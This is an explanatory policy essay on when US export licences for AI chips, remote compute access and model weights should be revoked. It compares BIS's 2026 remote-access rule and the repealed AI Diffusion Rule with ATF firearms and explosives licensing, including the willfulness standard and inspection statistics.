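# When a compute or model-weight licence should be revoked: willful violations, record-keeping failures and graduated penalties

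## Which licences for computing power and model weights exist today

A compute licence is a government's permission to export, install or rent out AI computing power above a set amount. A model-weight licence is permission to transfer model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. The US agency responsible is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports of goods with both civilian and military uses under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS has licensed exports of advanced chips for some years, but it extended licensing to the remote rental of those chips only on 19 November 2026. On the same day, it formally withdrew a control on model weights that it had never enforced.

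These rules are so new that there is little practice to show which violations should end a licence. Older licensing systems for guns, explosives, controlled drugs, finance and dual-use exports have rules on this, but they differ. One view is that a regulator should revoke a licence only for willful violations. Another is that serious record-keeping failures should also be grounds for revocation. A regulator may also keep revocation as the last step after warnings and fines, or withdraw a licence because it has become dangerous for the holder to keep it, regardless of who is at fault.

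Suppose a data centre in Malaysia holds a US licence for its chips and rents them to sixty corporate customers. BIS asks for records showing who owns those customers, and the operator has none for four of them. BIS could send a warning, impose a fine or revoke the licence, but knowing only that the records are missing is not enough to decide which. A clerk may have lost them in an office move, or the operator may never have asked the four customers for them. The operator may also have suspected that a Chinese company was behind all four and chosen not to check, or a manager may have known this and deleted the files.

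### Sanctions and degrees of fault

The EAR forbid certain shipments, transfers and uses, and a licence of this kind lifts the ban for particular goods, parties and purposes. Revocation ends the licence, and the holder must apply for a new one, if it may apply at all. Suspension stops the licence for a time or until the holder meets a condition, such as producing missing records. A denial order is broader than either because it bars a named company or person from taking part in exports subject to US rules. A compute provider that loses one licence may still buy chips under another, or buy them for a place and purpose that need no licence, but a provider under a denial order can do neither.

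A single breach can expose a company to several of these at once, as well as to criminal penalties. In May 2025, BIS warned industry that using certain Huawei chips risked violating the EAR and could lead to imprisonment, fines and loss of export privileges, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

Lawyers grade the holder's state of mind separately. Under strict liability, the holder answers for a breach whatever it knew or intended, even if a clerk simply lost the papers. Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable licence holder would take. An operator that never asked its customers who owned them is probably negligent. A reckless holder sees a serious risk and goes ahead. A willful violation requires a culpable state of mind, which statutes and courts define differently. Some require knowledge that the act was unlawful,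 while others accept plain indifference to a known duty. An operator that suspected a customer had a Chinese owner and chose not to ask is reckless by any definition. Whether its violation is also willful depends on which definition of willfulness applies, and that may decide whether it keeps its licence.

Three kinds of violation also need to be distinguished. A record-keeping lapse is a required record that is missing, late, incomplete or wrong, without proof that anyone meant to deceive. Falsification is knowingly making or keeping a false record. Diversion is passing licensed goods or access to someone not allowed to have them. The seriousness of the harm does not always match the degree of fault. Diversion does the harm that the licence exists to prevent, but it can happen to a careful operator whose customer lied, while an operator can falsify a file about a customer who turns out to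 be harmless.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Before November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could often rent one. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR. BIS reasoned that the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. Since November 2023, however, suppliers have needed a licence to ship advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips go to a third country, and BIS repeated in May 2026 that this requirement was still in force, according to Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026).

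The gap between renting and buying became a political problem in the autumn of 2026. The Commerce and Justice departments were investigating suspected chip diversion by Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and inspected the site with Singaporean authorities in June 2025, the same month Nvidia stopped selling to the company. Cantwell complained that Commerce had delayed restrictions despite repeated warnings. The new rule came out the same week as her letter. In a press release, BIS (2026) described the rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council.

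BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication while BIS was still collecting comments. Its central provision, the new § 744.24 of the EAR, requires suppliers to have a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it provides or will provide a large volume of computing power to a restricted company. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo (the EAR's Country Group D:5). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

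The licence threshold is 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance. Total processing performance, or TPP, is BIS's measure of a chip's computing power, and the aggregate is the sum over a group of chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that 12 million TPP is the maximum power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, which implies about 16,000 TPP per chip (12,000,000 ÷ 750). The threshold applies to the capacity that reaches restricted companies, not the data centre's total capacity. A data centre with 5,000 such chips that rents 700 of them to a Chinese company supplies 11.2 million TPP and stays under the threshold. If it rents out 800, it supplies 12.8 million TPP and its supplier needs a licence.

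An operator cannot stay under the threshold by spreading chips over "linked data centers", because BIS counts together sites that share resources and workloads over a network as one pool. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators consider separating the capacity that serves restricted customers from the rest. How to count several customers is less clear. Katten refers to 12 million TPP provided to "a" restricted company and advises operators to keep a tally for each customer group, while Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) refers to the amount provided to restricted "companies". Two unrelated Chinese customers with 400 chips each would put an operator over the threshold if their chips are added together, but not if each customer is counted separately. Because of this ambiguity, an operator could cross the threshold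 in good faith, and a penalty system that ignores fault would treat it the same as one that crossed knowingly.

Two further features make ownership records central to the scheme. First, the rule also applies when the customer who signs the contract is from an unrestricted country but trains models for a restricted company or supplies models to one. Second, BIS treats a change of use as a transfer. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) gives the example of a customer in a restricted country logging in to use a chip that sits lawfully in an overseas data centre. If that customer's use takes the total past the threshold, the operator needs authorisation from BIS, even if the chip has not moved and the operator had no part in the original shipment. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced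 AI Chips* (2026), BIS made no exception for American-run data centres abroad.

Another part of the rule applies based on destination, regardless of use. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. This brings the number of countries subject to such a requirement to about 45, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The five-country requirement does not apply to recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent if the supplier files monthly reports. The Malaysian data centre in the example could therefore need its licence because of its location alone, and the identity of its customers is a second, independent reason.

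### What the rule demands in records, and what a breach costs

Most of the rule's record-keeping duties fall on suppliers. A supplier must obtain, and be able to hand over, information about how the foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reads this as a duty to keep the records as well as collect them. If the data centre does not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt. A supplier that ships without a licence must also tell the recipient that a later change to restricted use will require authorisation.

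The monthly reports for the five countries are due by the first business day of the following month. They must give the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, the classification and product name, the total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date. A missed deadline is easy to prove but is weak evidence that chips were diverted. Without an ownership check, however, nobody can tell whether the threshold applies.

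Some gaps in operators' records will come from old contracts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that existing agreements may not give operators the information they now need about their customers' customers. An operator can ask for it, but the customer can lawfully decline. Katten advises writing audit, suspension and termination rights into new contracts. Once operators have had time to do so, an old contract will be a weaker excuse for a missing record, and a regulator could reasonably treat the same gap more severely in 2028 than in the rule's first months.

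Data centres that were already serving restricted companies above the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days of the effective date, which is 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions." This is the most direct statement in the rule's preamble of what an operator stands to lose. The operator risks losing its future supply of chips, which makes the penalty similar to a denial order aimed at one class of goods. It is not revocation, because the operator has no licence to revoke. BIS lists import restrictions, new licence requirements and a downgrade in export-control status as consequences for countries that tolerate evasion. Foreign persons involved in evasion may face temporary export prohibitions or a place on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties subject to special licence requirements. BIS does not distinguish deliberate breaches from careless ones in setting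 out these consequences.

Law firms have found several points unsettled here. WilmerHale notes that BIS did not define the "significant" computing power that brings an existing data centre under the deadline, though it presumably means the 12-million threshold, or identify which prohibition the licence would lift. Legal 500 asks what happens to an operator that applies in time but has no answer when the 90 days run out. The treatment of recommender systems, the programs that rank products or posts for users, is also unclear. BIS exempts computing power used only for these systems if the supplier files a report, but Katten finds a passage in the preamble under which operators serving them would need a licence after 90 days. Until BIS resolves these points, revoking a licence for a mistake on any of them would be hard to justify.

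Under these provisions, the data centre with four empty folders may be unable to buy its next generation of chips, even if it never receives a formal penalty or a warning letter. Its suppliers cannot show that they made the necessary checks, so they must resolve the doubt, seek a licence of their own or stop shipping.

BIS will review licence applications for restricted data-centre use case by case, but according to Legal 500, it is still unclear which factors BIS will weigh. A holder who doesn't know why BIS granted a licence has difficulty judging which later change would lead BIS to revoke it.

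There is also some doubt about whether BIS has the power to license remote access. WilmerHale notes that BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it authority over access through cloud services, and that the bill has not become law. If a court found that BIS needed that statute, remote access would never have required a licence, and revoking one would have no legal effect. The older requirements for physical shipments do not depend on that statute.

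### The AI Diffusion Rule and its stated grounds for revocation

The clearest written grounds for revoking a compute provider's permission are in a scheme that BIS has now repealed. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* created the Data Center Validated End-User programme in October 2024. A validated end-user is a buyer whom BIS has vetted in advance, so that suppliers can ship to it without seeking a licence each time. Three months later, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, enlarged the programme and made it part of a much larger system.

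The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for the United States' closest partners. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), many countries would have had a presumption of approval up to a national cap, and more sensitive ones a presumption of denial. A low-volume exception would have allowed up to 26.9 million TPP a year to each recipient, or about 1,700 chips at the H100 rate used above. WilmerHale calls the 2026 threshold notably low by comparison, but the two limits measure different things. The older one counted chips shipped to one buyer in a calendar year, while the 2026 threshold counts computing power made available to restricted companies, whenever the chips arrived.

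The same rule introduced the control on model weights. BIS gave the weights of the most advanced closed-weight models, those whose weights are unpublished, their own export classification, ECCN 4E091, and required a licence to export them. Validated data centres could store such weights only in listed partner countries, or in facilities that companies from those countries owned or operated elsewhere, except in Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. They had to keep the weights on dedicated devices and limit how fast any connected interface could output data, so that nobody could copy the weights out piece by piece. Revoking a licence could have stopped further transfers but would not have deleted a copy already abroad, a weakness that revocation does not have with chips still on order.

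The conditions BIS attached to validated status required an operator to monitor its end users, tell BIS whenever it failed to meet a requirement, keep all related records for five years, hand them over on request and cooperate with audits. Under the paragraph containing these duties, failure to comply with BIS could lead to revocation. Under a general clause, any failure to adhere to the conditions could lead to revocation "on a national or global basis", denial of export licences or other penalties. Where an operator's status rested on an agreement between its government and the United States, either government could end the agreement, and the operator might then lose its status without having done anything wrong.

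Under this text, BIS could have revoked the status of the operator with four empty folders. It could also have done so for a late inventory of chips, which operators had to file every February and August, or for handing chips to a Chinese military supplier. The conditions do not distinguish between degrees of fault or set an order for the penalties. The only gradation is geographical, since BIS could withdraw status in one country and leave it in place elsewhere. This is useful for a provider with many sites, where the fault may lie with one local manager. Otherwise the conditions said only what BIS "may" do, so an operator reading them could not have worked out how severe the penalty for a missing record would be.

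BIS never used this discretion. On 13 May 2025, two days before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule removed the country tiers, ECCN 4E091 and the data-centre programme from the EAR. BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* describes this change as formalising the earlier decision. The general Validated End-User programme, which is not specific to data centres, remains. BIS no longer has an export classification for model weights under which it could grant or revoke a licence.

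### Certifications in the January 2026 rule on H200 exports

Some current licences rest on promises made in advance. Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse applications to export high-performance AI chips to China. It then began reviewing applications case by case for some less powerful chips, including Nvidia's H200, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits this case-by-case review to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000.

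The applicant must certify several facts listed in the Federal Register. Shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States, and production for China may not take factory capacity away from chips for American users. The transaction must not fall under the existing bans on certain users and uses, and the chips must undergo third-party testing before they leave the country. The applicant must also certify that the company receiving the chips will use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to prevent remote access by unauthorised parties.

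Breaches of some of these certifications would be much easier to prove than others. The half-of-US-shipments cap can be checked by comparing two totals in a sales ledger. Whether a Chinese buyer screened its customers rigorously is a matter of judgement, and the evidence is in the buyer's files, which the exporter doesn't control. If an unauthorised user gains access, BIS would have to determine whether the exporter knew at the time of certification that the screening was poor, or whether the screening was sound and later failed. In the first case the certification was false, and the breach is close to falsification. In the second, the exporter may have done nothing worse than trust its customer, though the security harm could be just as great.

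### Proposals that are not law

Several proposals would go further than the export rules, but nobody holds a licence under any of them. In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require compute providers to run know-your-customer checks, as banks do, so that it could see who was training the most capable models. Senators including Mitt Romney and Jack Reed introduced a bill, S.5616, in 2024 for federal oversight of frontier AI, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. ControlAI, a campaign group, has proposed a compute licence.

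Revoking a licence to operate as a compute provider would have much wider consequences than revoking an export licence. An export licence permits particular shipments or a particular use, and a company that loses one can usually keep serving its other customers with the chips it has. If the licence covered the business itself, revocation would cut off all sixty of the data centre's customers, including the fifty-six whose paperwork was in order.

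## The case for revoking only after willful violations

Revocation can hurt customers who did nothing wrong, so one position is that regulators should revoke a licence only if the holder broke a rule on purpose, or knew of a duty and did not care whether they met it. Other violators would get a warning, a deadline or a smaller penalty. Congress wrote this standard into US firearms law in 1986, and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which licenses gun dealers, makers and importers, has applied it since under administrations that disagreed sharply about how strict to be.

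### How the firearms statute works

Under 18 U.S.C. 923(e) (*§ 923. Licensing*), the Attorney General may revoke a licence if the holder "has willfully violated" any provision of the federal firearms chapter or any regulation under it. A dealer can lose the licence for willfully leaving a sales record blank, just as for willfully selling to a felon. ATF has noted that courts regard a single willful violation as enough. The main limit on the power to revoke is therefore the requirement that the violation be willful.

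The only violation that can lose a dealer the licence without a finding of willfulness is failing to have gun locks or similar safety devices available, unless the shortage is due to theft, delayed orders or a similar cause. Congress may have been stricter about this duty because it is easy to understand and check. A compute statute could likewise allow revocation without willfulness for breaches of a few plain safety duties, such as keeping model weights on dedicated devices, and still require willfulness for everything else.

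Under section 923(f), the Attorney General must give the dealer written notice of the specific grounds before the revocation takes effect, hold a hearing if the dealer wants one, and postpone the revocation on request. According to ATF's *Revocation of Firearms Licenses*, the dealer has 15 days to ask for the hearing and may bring a lawyer, employees and documents. ATF's local director of industry operations decides the case, and also issues the original notice under ATF's *Federal Firearms Administrative Action Policy and Procedures* (2025), the order that currently guides its inspectors. If the director confirms the revocation, the dealer has 60 days to petition a federal district court, and must stop trading in the meantime unless the director or the court allows otherwise.

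The court reviews the case de novo, meaning it decides the matter afresh instead of asking only whether ATF's decision was reasonable. It may consider evidence that nobody raised at the hearing. This is an important safeguard when the same official brings the case and judges it.

If a court acquits a dealer of criminal charges, the Attorney General may not revoke the licence on the same facts. The bar also applies if the prosecution ends otherwise, unless the government drops the charges before trial. This is generous to dealers, because an acquittal means only that prosecutors did not prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, while ATF's director can revoke a licence on a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not). A dealer who probably did sell to traffickers can therefore keep the licence after a failed prosecution. In a compute statute, the same bar would make it risky to prosecute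 a provider for diversion before revoking its licence. A defender of the willfulness rule can reject this bar, since either works without the other.

### Why Congress added the word "willfully"

The U.S. Congress' *Firearms Owners' Protection Act* (1986) inserted "willfully" before "violated" in the revocation clause, wrote de novo review into the text and created the acquittal bar. Congress found that existing firearms laws and enforcement policies needed correction to protect citizens' constitutional rights. The sponsor, James McClure, said in the *Senate Floor Debates* that the Act was meant to protect honest owners and dealers from the kind of abuse they had suffered in the past.

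The Senate Judiciary Committee's *S.914 Report*, written in 1984 on an earlier version of the bill, is more specific. The committee wanted "to ensure that licenses are not revoked for inadvertent errors or technical mistakes." It had heard from a dealer who was arrested and convicted for not recording sales from his personal collection, after federal agents had told him he didn't need to. It had also heard of dealers who were acquitted and then had to pay for a second defence when revocation proceedings followed.

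The committee also cited the reasoning in a 1974 court decision, *Rich v. United States*. The government must issue a firearms licence to any qualified applicant who has not willfully broken the law. A dealer who lost a licence over an innocent error could therefore apply for a new one at once, and the government would have to grant it. The court thought Congress could not have intended such pointless revocations. This argument does not apply directly to computing power, because BIS decides many applications case by case and a provider that lost its licence over a mistake would have no right to get it back. Losing a licence over a mistake would therefore do more harm to a compute provider than to a gun dealer, which strengthens the case for the willfulness rule.

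### The general right to put things right

A more general statute gives careless holders of other federal licences some protection. Under 5 U.S.C. 558(c), in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, an agency must give the holder written notice of the facts or conduct in question and an opportunity "to demonstrate or achieve compliance" before it begins proceedings to withdraw, suspend or revoke a licence. A holder with missing records could use that time to find or rebuild them, and so keep the licence.

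Licence holders lose this protection if the violation was willful, or if public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. Section 558(c) draws the same line between willful and other violations as firearms law, but it protects holders less. A gun dealer cannot lose a licence over innocent errors, apart from breaches of the gun-lock duty, while a holder protected only by section 558(c) gets one chance to correct such errors and may lose the licence if they remain. The exception for public interest or safety is also broad, and an agency that licenses advanced chips on national-security grounds would probably want to use it often. If Congress exempted a compute regulator from the Administrative Procedure Act, providers would have a similar right only if Congress wrote one into the licensing statute.

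### Fair notice and the arithmetic of error

A licence holder can be sure of avoiding willful violations, because they require knowing of a duty and disregarding it, but it can't be sure of avoiding every violation when the duty is unclear. For example, the November 2026 remote-access rule leaves open whether unrelated restricted customers count together towards the threshold. An operator that counted them separately in good faith is in much the same position as the dealer with the personal collection. Under a willfulness rule, it would keep its licence at least until BIS had settled the question and told it the answer.

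Even where the duties are clear, nobody who keeps enough records will keep them perfectly. Suppose a compute provider has 20,000 customer files with 25 entries each, or 500,000 entries. If its staff get 99.9% of them right, about 500 are still wrong. To have an even chance of making no errors, the provider would need an error rate of about one in 720,000. A small provider with the same accuracy and only 20 files has 500 entries, and a 61% chance that all of them are correct (0.999^500). A rule that allowed revocation for any violation would therefore expose every large provider to revocation and spare most of the smallest ones, even though all of them were equally careful. The regulator could revoke a large provider's licence at any time, for any reason, and cite a real violation.

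The standard gun sales form has nearly 100 entries, so a shop selling a few thousand guns a year has hundreds of thousands of chances to make a mistake. This argument comes from a lawsuit against ATF, as reported in *Faced With Litigation (and the Election), ATF Quietly Backed Off Zero Tolerance* (2025) by NRA-ILA, the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association. The most common violation in ATF's *Fact Sheet* for fiscal year 2025 is failure to keep an accurate, complete and timely record of guns acquired and sold, with 40,763 instances. About a third of that year's inspections (2,860 of 8,472) ended in a report of violations, a warning or revocation. Under an "any violation" rule, ATF could have revoked the licences of all those dealers.

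A willfulness rule is more important as a protection against excessive punishment when a regulator has few penalties to choose from. ATF can fine a dealer or suspend a licence only for certain knowing violations of the laws on background checks and gun locks. For most other breaches it must either revoke or warn. BIS has more options, so that protection would be less necessary there.

### Livelihood and self-reporting

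A gun dealer who loses a licence usually can't return to the trade. Prince Law's *ATF Publishes New Agency Direction and Invites Some Revoked FFL's to Reapply* (2025), a post by a law firm that advises dealers, reports that ATF has long kept the people responsible for a revoked licence from holding or helping to run another one. It seems harsh to end someone's career over a mistake that any competent person might make. This argument is weaker for a large cloud company, which has other business and other licences, than for a firm that only rents out chips.

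The incentive to report one's own mistakes matters for companies of any size, because regulators see very little for themselves. The Justice Department's inspector general (DOJ OIG) counted 729 ATF investigators for about 131,000 licence holders in fiscal year 2021. Smoking Gun's *Trump DOJ Ends Policy That Shuttered Dangerous Gun Dealers*, a report by a gun-safety group, puts the share of holders inspected at 5.1% in fiscal 2022 and 6.6% in 2023, or one visit every 15 to 20 years. ATF therefore depends heavily on dealers to disclose that a gun is missing or that they failed to run a background check. If an admission can lead to revocation, a dealer has good reason to say nothing. The 2025 order therefore directs officials to consider whether the dealer reported the violation before the inspection.

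This is plausible, but nobody has shown how large the effect is. ATF's annual tables do not include self-reports, so they cannot show whether dealers disclosed less when the agency was strict and more when it relented.

### The "zero tolerance" policy, 2021 to 2025

The Biden administration announced a stricter policy in June 2021. ATF would seek to revoke the licence of any dealer who willfully

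- transferred a gun to someone the law bars from having one,
- failed to run a required background check,
- falsified records,
- failed to respond to a request to trace a gun used in a crime, or
- refused to let ATF inspect.

The administration called this "zero tolerance" for willful violations. Revocation still required willfulness, as it did under the statute. The main change was that officials lost most of their discretion to warn a dealer instead of seeking revocation, because ATF would issue a notice of revocation "absent extraordinary circumstances".

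The harder dispute was over how ATF proved willfulness. NRA-ILA quotes a January 2022 order in which ATF treated the listed violations as inherently willful and told inspectors to use earlier inspections as evidence, even those that had found no violations. ATF reasoned that a dealer who had followed a rule before must have known about it. That is sound proof of knowledge, but willfulness requires more than knowing the rule. A dealer who fills in 3,000 forms correctly and then writes "USA" in the "County" box on the next one knows the rule but has made a mistake.

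The Trace (2024), a news outlet that covers guns, reported that ATF revoked three times as many licences in fiscal 2022 as in the year before, on a similar number of inspections. Smoking Gun calculates that revocations averaged 4.5 a month from October 2010 to mid-2021 and 9.5 a month under the policy. The true increase was probably larger, because the second figure appears to cover only the five listed violations, and ATF revoked 195 licences in total in fiscal 2024, or about 16 a month.

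Michael Cargill, a gun-shop owner in Austin, Texas, sued ATF over its zero-tolerance policy in 2022. ATF issued a revised order in August 2024, and Cargill dropped his case in January 2025 after learning of it. *Federal Firearms Administrative Action Policy and Procedures* (2024), the revised order, kept the words "zero tolerance" and the five violations, but officials now had to accept that one or even a few inadvertent errors on a form might not be willful, even if the dealer knew the rule. Errors that continued or increased after a warning could still be strong evidence of plain indifference. Revocations fell slightly over the four months after the revision, and in December 2024 there were only six, according to The Trace.

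ATF repealed the policy on 7 April 2025 (ATF, *Enhanced Regulatory Enforcement Policy*, 2025), after President Trump issued an executive order on gun rights. The order replacing the policy is dated 6 May. In an ATF press release later that month, the agency's acting director, Daniel Driscoll, said that some dealers had faced penalties for mistakes as simple as forgetting to put their licence number on a form (ATF, 2025).

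The new order keeps the old definition of "willful", which is purposeful disregard, plain indifference or reckless disregard of a known legal obligation. It changes the lists of violations that call for revocation, which Smoking Gun's *ATF Reverses Course* compares line by line. "Failing" to run a background check became "refusing" to do so. Failing to create a required record now counts only if it happens "repeatedly". Possessing an unlawful machine gun, once a reason to recommend revocation, now generally leads to a warning conference, a formal meeting at which officials and the dealer discuss how to fix the violations.

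ATF also invited anyone who lost or surrendered a licence because of the 2021 policy, or whose application it refused because of that policy, to apply again (*Protecting Second Amendment Rights*, 2025). Yet ATF had found every revoked dealer to be a willful violator, and its own 2025 order makes refusal the default for applicants with a listed willful violation. The invitation makes sense only if ATF now doubts some of those earlier findings. As of its last update in March 2026, ATF's page about its reforms listed no further change of policy.

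ATF's tables show how inspection outcomes changed between the last full year of the policy and the year of its repeal. The first column comes from ATF's *Fact Sheet* (2025) and the second from the 2026 edition.

| Outcome of inspection | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No violations | 5,207 | 4,604 |
| Report of violations | 1,689 | 1,553 |
| Warning letter | 721 | 677 |
| Warning conference | 214 | 547 |
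| Licence surrendered or out of business | 1,488 | 881 |
| Revocation | 195 | 83 |
| Other | 182 | 127 |
| **All inspections** | **9,696** | **8,472** |

Revocations fell from 2.0% of inspections to 1.0%, while warning conferences rose from 2.2% to 6.5%. The number of ATF investigators also fell, from 857 to 722. That may explain why ATF made fewer inspections, but not why a smaller share of them ended in revocation. Fiscal 2025 began in October 2024, so about half of it fell under the old policy, and the new policy's full effect may be larger. Licence surrenders are hard to interpret because ATF counts dealers who gave up a licence under threat together with those who retired. For fiscal 2023, Smoking Gun reports 8,689 inspections and 166 warning conferences, and The Trace describes revocations in both 2023 and 2024 as record highs.

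Congress did not change the revocation clause during these years. The share of inspections ending in revocation halved within a year because officials changed how readily they inferred willfulness and what they did when they found it. A compute statute that relied on the word "willful" alone would expose providers to the same swings. Its drafters would need to specify what counts as proof of willfulness and, in particular, that past compliance doesn't turn a later slip into a willful violation.

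### Clerical errors or serious violations?

The gun industry says that ATF ruined honest businesses over paperwork in these years. NRA-ILA argues that dealers who hired lawyers often saved their licences, while many family businesses could not afford to fight. In *Farewell Zero Tolerance*, a training session for the gun trade, Graham and Clark describe the 2025 order as "similar" to the one in force before the policy, so in the industry's view ATF has gone back to normal.

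Gun-safety groups say ATF was at last acting on violations it had long excused. Smoking Gun counts 1,087 dealers with listed violations from July 2021 to the end of 2024. Of these, 642 lost or surrendered their licences, and the other 41% kept theirs because ATF found extraordinary circumstances or they won at a hearing. The losses and surrenders averaged about 183 a year, or 0.14% of all licence holders. Where ATF had published its inspection reports, about two-thirds of the revoked dealers had repeated earlier violations.

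The most useful evidence comes from The Trace, which reviewed inspection records for revocations in 2021 and 2022. Most of the dealers had done something serious, such as trafficking guns or lying to investigators, but a few lost their licences over minor errors like a wrong reference number. In roughly a fifth of the cases, supervisors overruled a recommendation to give a warning, often citing the policy. The gun-safety groups therefore seem to be right about the typical case, but the industry has a point about the rest. A supervisor may have good reasons to overrule an inspector, so these revocations were not all unjust, but in many of them the supervisor seems to have revoked the licence because of the policy.

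Both accounts are now harder to check. According to a law-firm summary, *ATF Announces Firearms Regulatory Reforms and Renewed Partnership with Firearms Industry*, ATF has removed from its website the inspection reports on dealers who lost their licences, to spare them reputational harm.

### Does the rule protect careless holders?

The main objection to the willfulness rule is that it rewards ignorance. A provider that never trains its staff, reads the regulations or asks who owns its customers may do more harm than one that breaks the rules deliberately, yet it can truthfully say that it did not mean to break any rule.

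Willfulness covers more than intent. Courts differ over how much knowledge they require, but ATF treats plain indifference to a known duty as willful, and a licence holder can't easily deny knowing its duties. Under the 2025 order, officials may infer knowledge from a dealer's experience in the trade, easily available guidance, or the dealer's own lack of records. Once a regulator has explained a duty to a holder in writing, the holder can no longer claim ignorance, and a second breach of the same kind can itself be evidence of indifference.

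The case of PF Custom Guns, a gunsmith in Asheville, North Carolina, shows how the ordinary willfulness standard lets a regulator try correction first and revoke later. ATF found 11 violations there in 2017, including record-keeping failures and guns with obliterated serial numbers. Instead of revoking the licence, officials went through the rules with the owner, who promised to count his stock every year and later attended an ATF seminar. When inspectors returned in May 2021, they found nine violations, five of them repeats. The owner had not done the annual counts, could not account for several guns and said he had been very busy. ATF concluded that he was plainly indifferent to the law and revoked the licence.

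But almost five years passed between the first inspection and the final notice of revocation in June 2022, and the outcome depended on ATF returning and being willing to act. In 2016, after ATF notified Arrowhead Pawn, a shop in Georgia, of repeat violations, the shop replied that its staff were too busy to conduct sales properly. According to Smoking Gun, it kept selling guns until the 2021 policy took effect. Such cases may return under the 2025 order. A dealer who repeats similar violations within five years of a warning, without significant improvement, now generally merits a warning conference, even if the errors are material and not clearly inadvertent. Officials may still revoke if they find the repeated violations willful, but if they usually hold another meeting instead, the reply to the objection is much weaker.

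A compute regulator could move faster. BIS could write to the Malaysian operator with four missing ownership records, explain the duty and give it 60 days. If the operator still had no records after that and was still renting chips to the four customers, it could hardly claim an honest mistake. If the customers had refused to answer, it could show good faith by cutting them off. This would deal with a careless operator in months, but a restricted company might have finished training a model on the operator's chips before the first letter arrived.

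## The case for revoking over failures of record-keeping

Some argue that a serious failure to keep records should be enough to revoke a licence, even if nobody can show that the holder meant to break a rule. They point out that BIS can't watch a data centre in Malaysia assign chips to customers hour by hour, so it relies on the operator to record who used them and keep the files. Without those files, BIS can't tell whether the operator met its other duties to stay under the threshold, screen its customers and serve only the users its licence allows.

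US law requires anyone who distributes or dispenses controlled drugs to register with the Drug Enforcement Administration and account for the drugs. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authorities Under the Controlled Substances Act to Combat the Opioid Crisis* (2018) describes a closed system of distribution, in which patients need not register because the drugs they hold have already left the system. To check a clinic, an auditor takes the opening stock, adds what came in, subtracts what the clinic dispensed or destroyed, and compares the result with the drugs on the shelf. If the clinic never took an opening inventory or kept no log of what it dispensed, the auditor can't calculate how much should be there.

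Computing power is harder to audit than pills. An inspector can count the chips in a building, but used chip time leaves no stock to count, and nobody can tell by looking at a chip in June who was using it in March. The argument that records are themselves the means of control therefore applies more strongly to a compute provider than to a pharmacy.

### The explosives rule

ATF licenses both gun dealers and explosives dealers, but the test for revoking an explosives licence is different. *18 USC 843*(d) lets the Attorney General revoke one if "in the opinion of the Attorney General" the holder has violated any provision of the explosives chapter or any regulation under it. The word "willfully" doesn't appear. ATF describes its power in the same terms and gives the decision to the director of industry operations, the local official who also decides gun cases.

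| | Guns (18 U.S.C. 923) | Explosives (18 U.S.C. 843) |
|---|---|---|
| Breach that allows revocation | A willful violation, or failing to have gun locks available | Any violation |
| When the holder must receive notice | Before the revocation takes effect | Before it takes effect or at the same time |
| Past breach that bars a new licence | A willful violation | A willful violation |

An explosives dealer could therefore lose the licence over a missing entry in a stock book, without any inquiry into the dealer's state of mind. The text shows that ATF has this power, but not how often ATF uses it against careless holders. The dealer also has a general right under 5 U.S.C. 558(c) to correct an innocent breach first, but ATF could easily invoke the public-safety exception for a store of dynamite.

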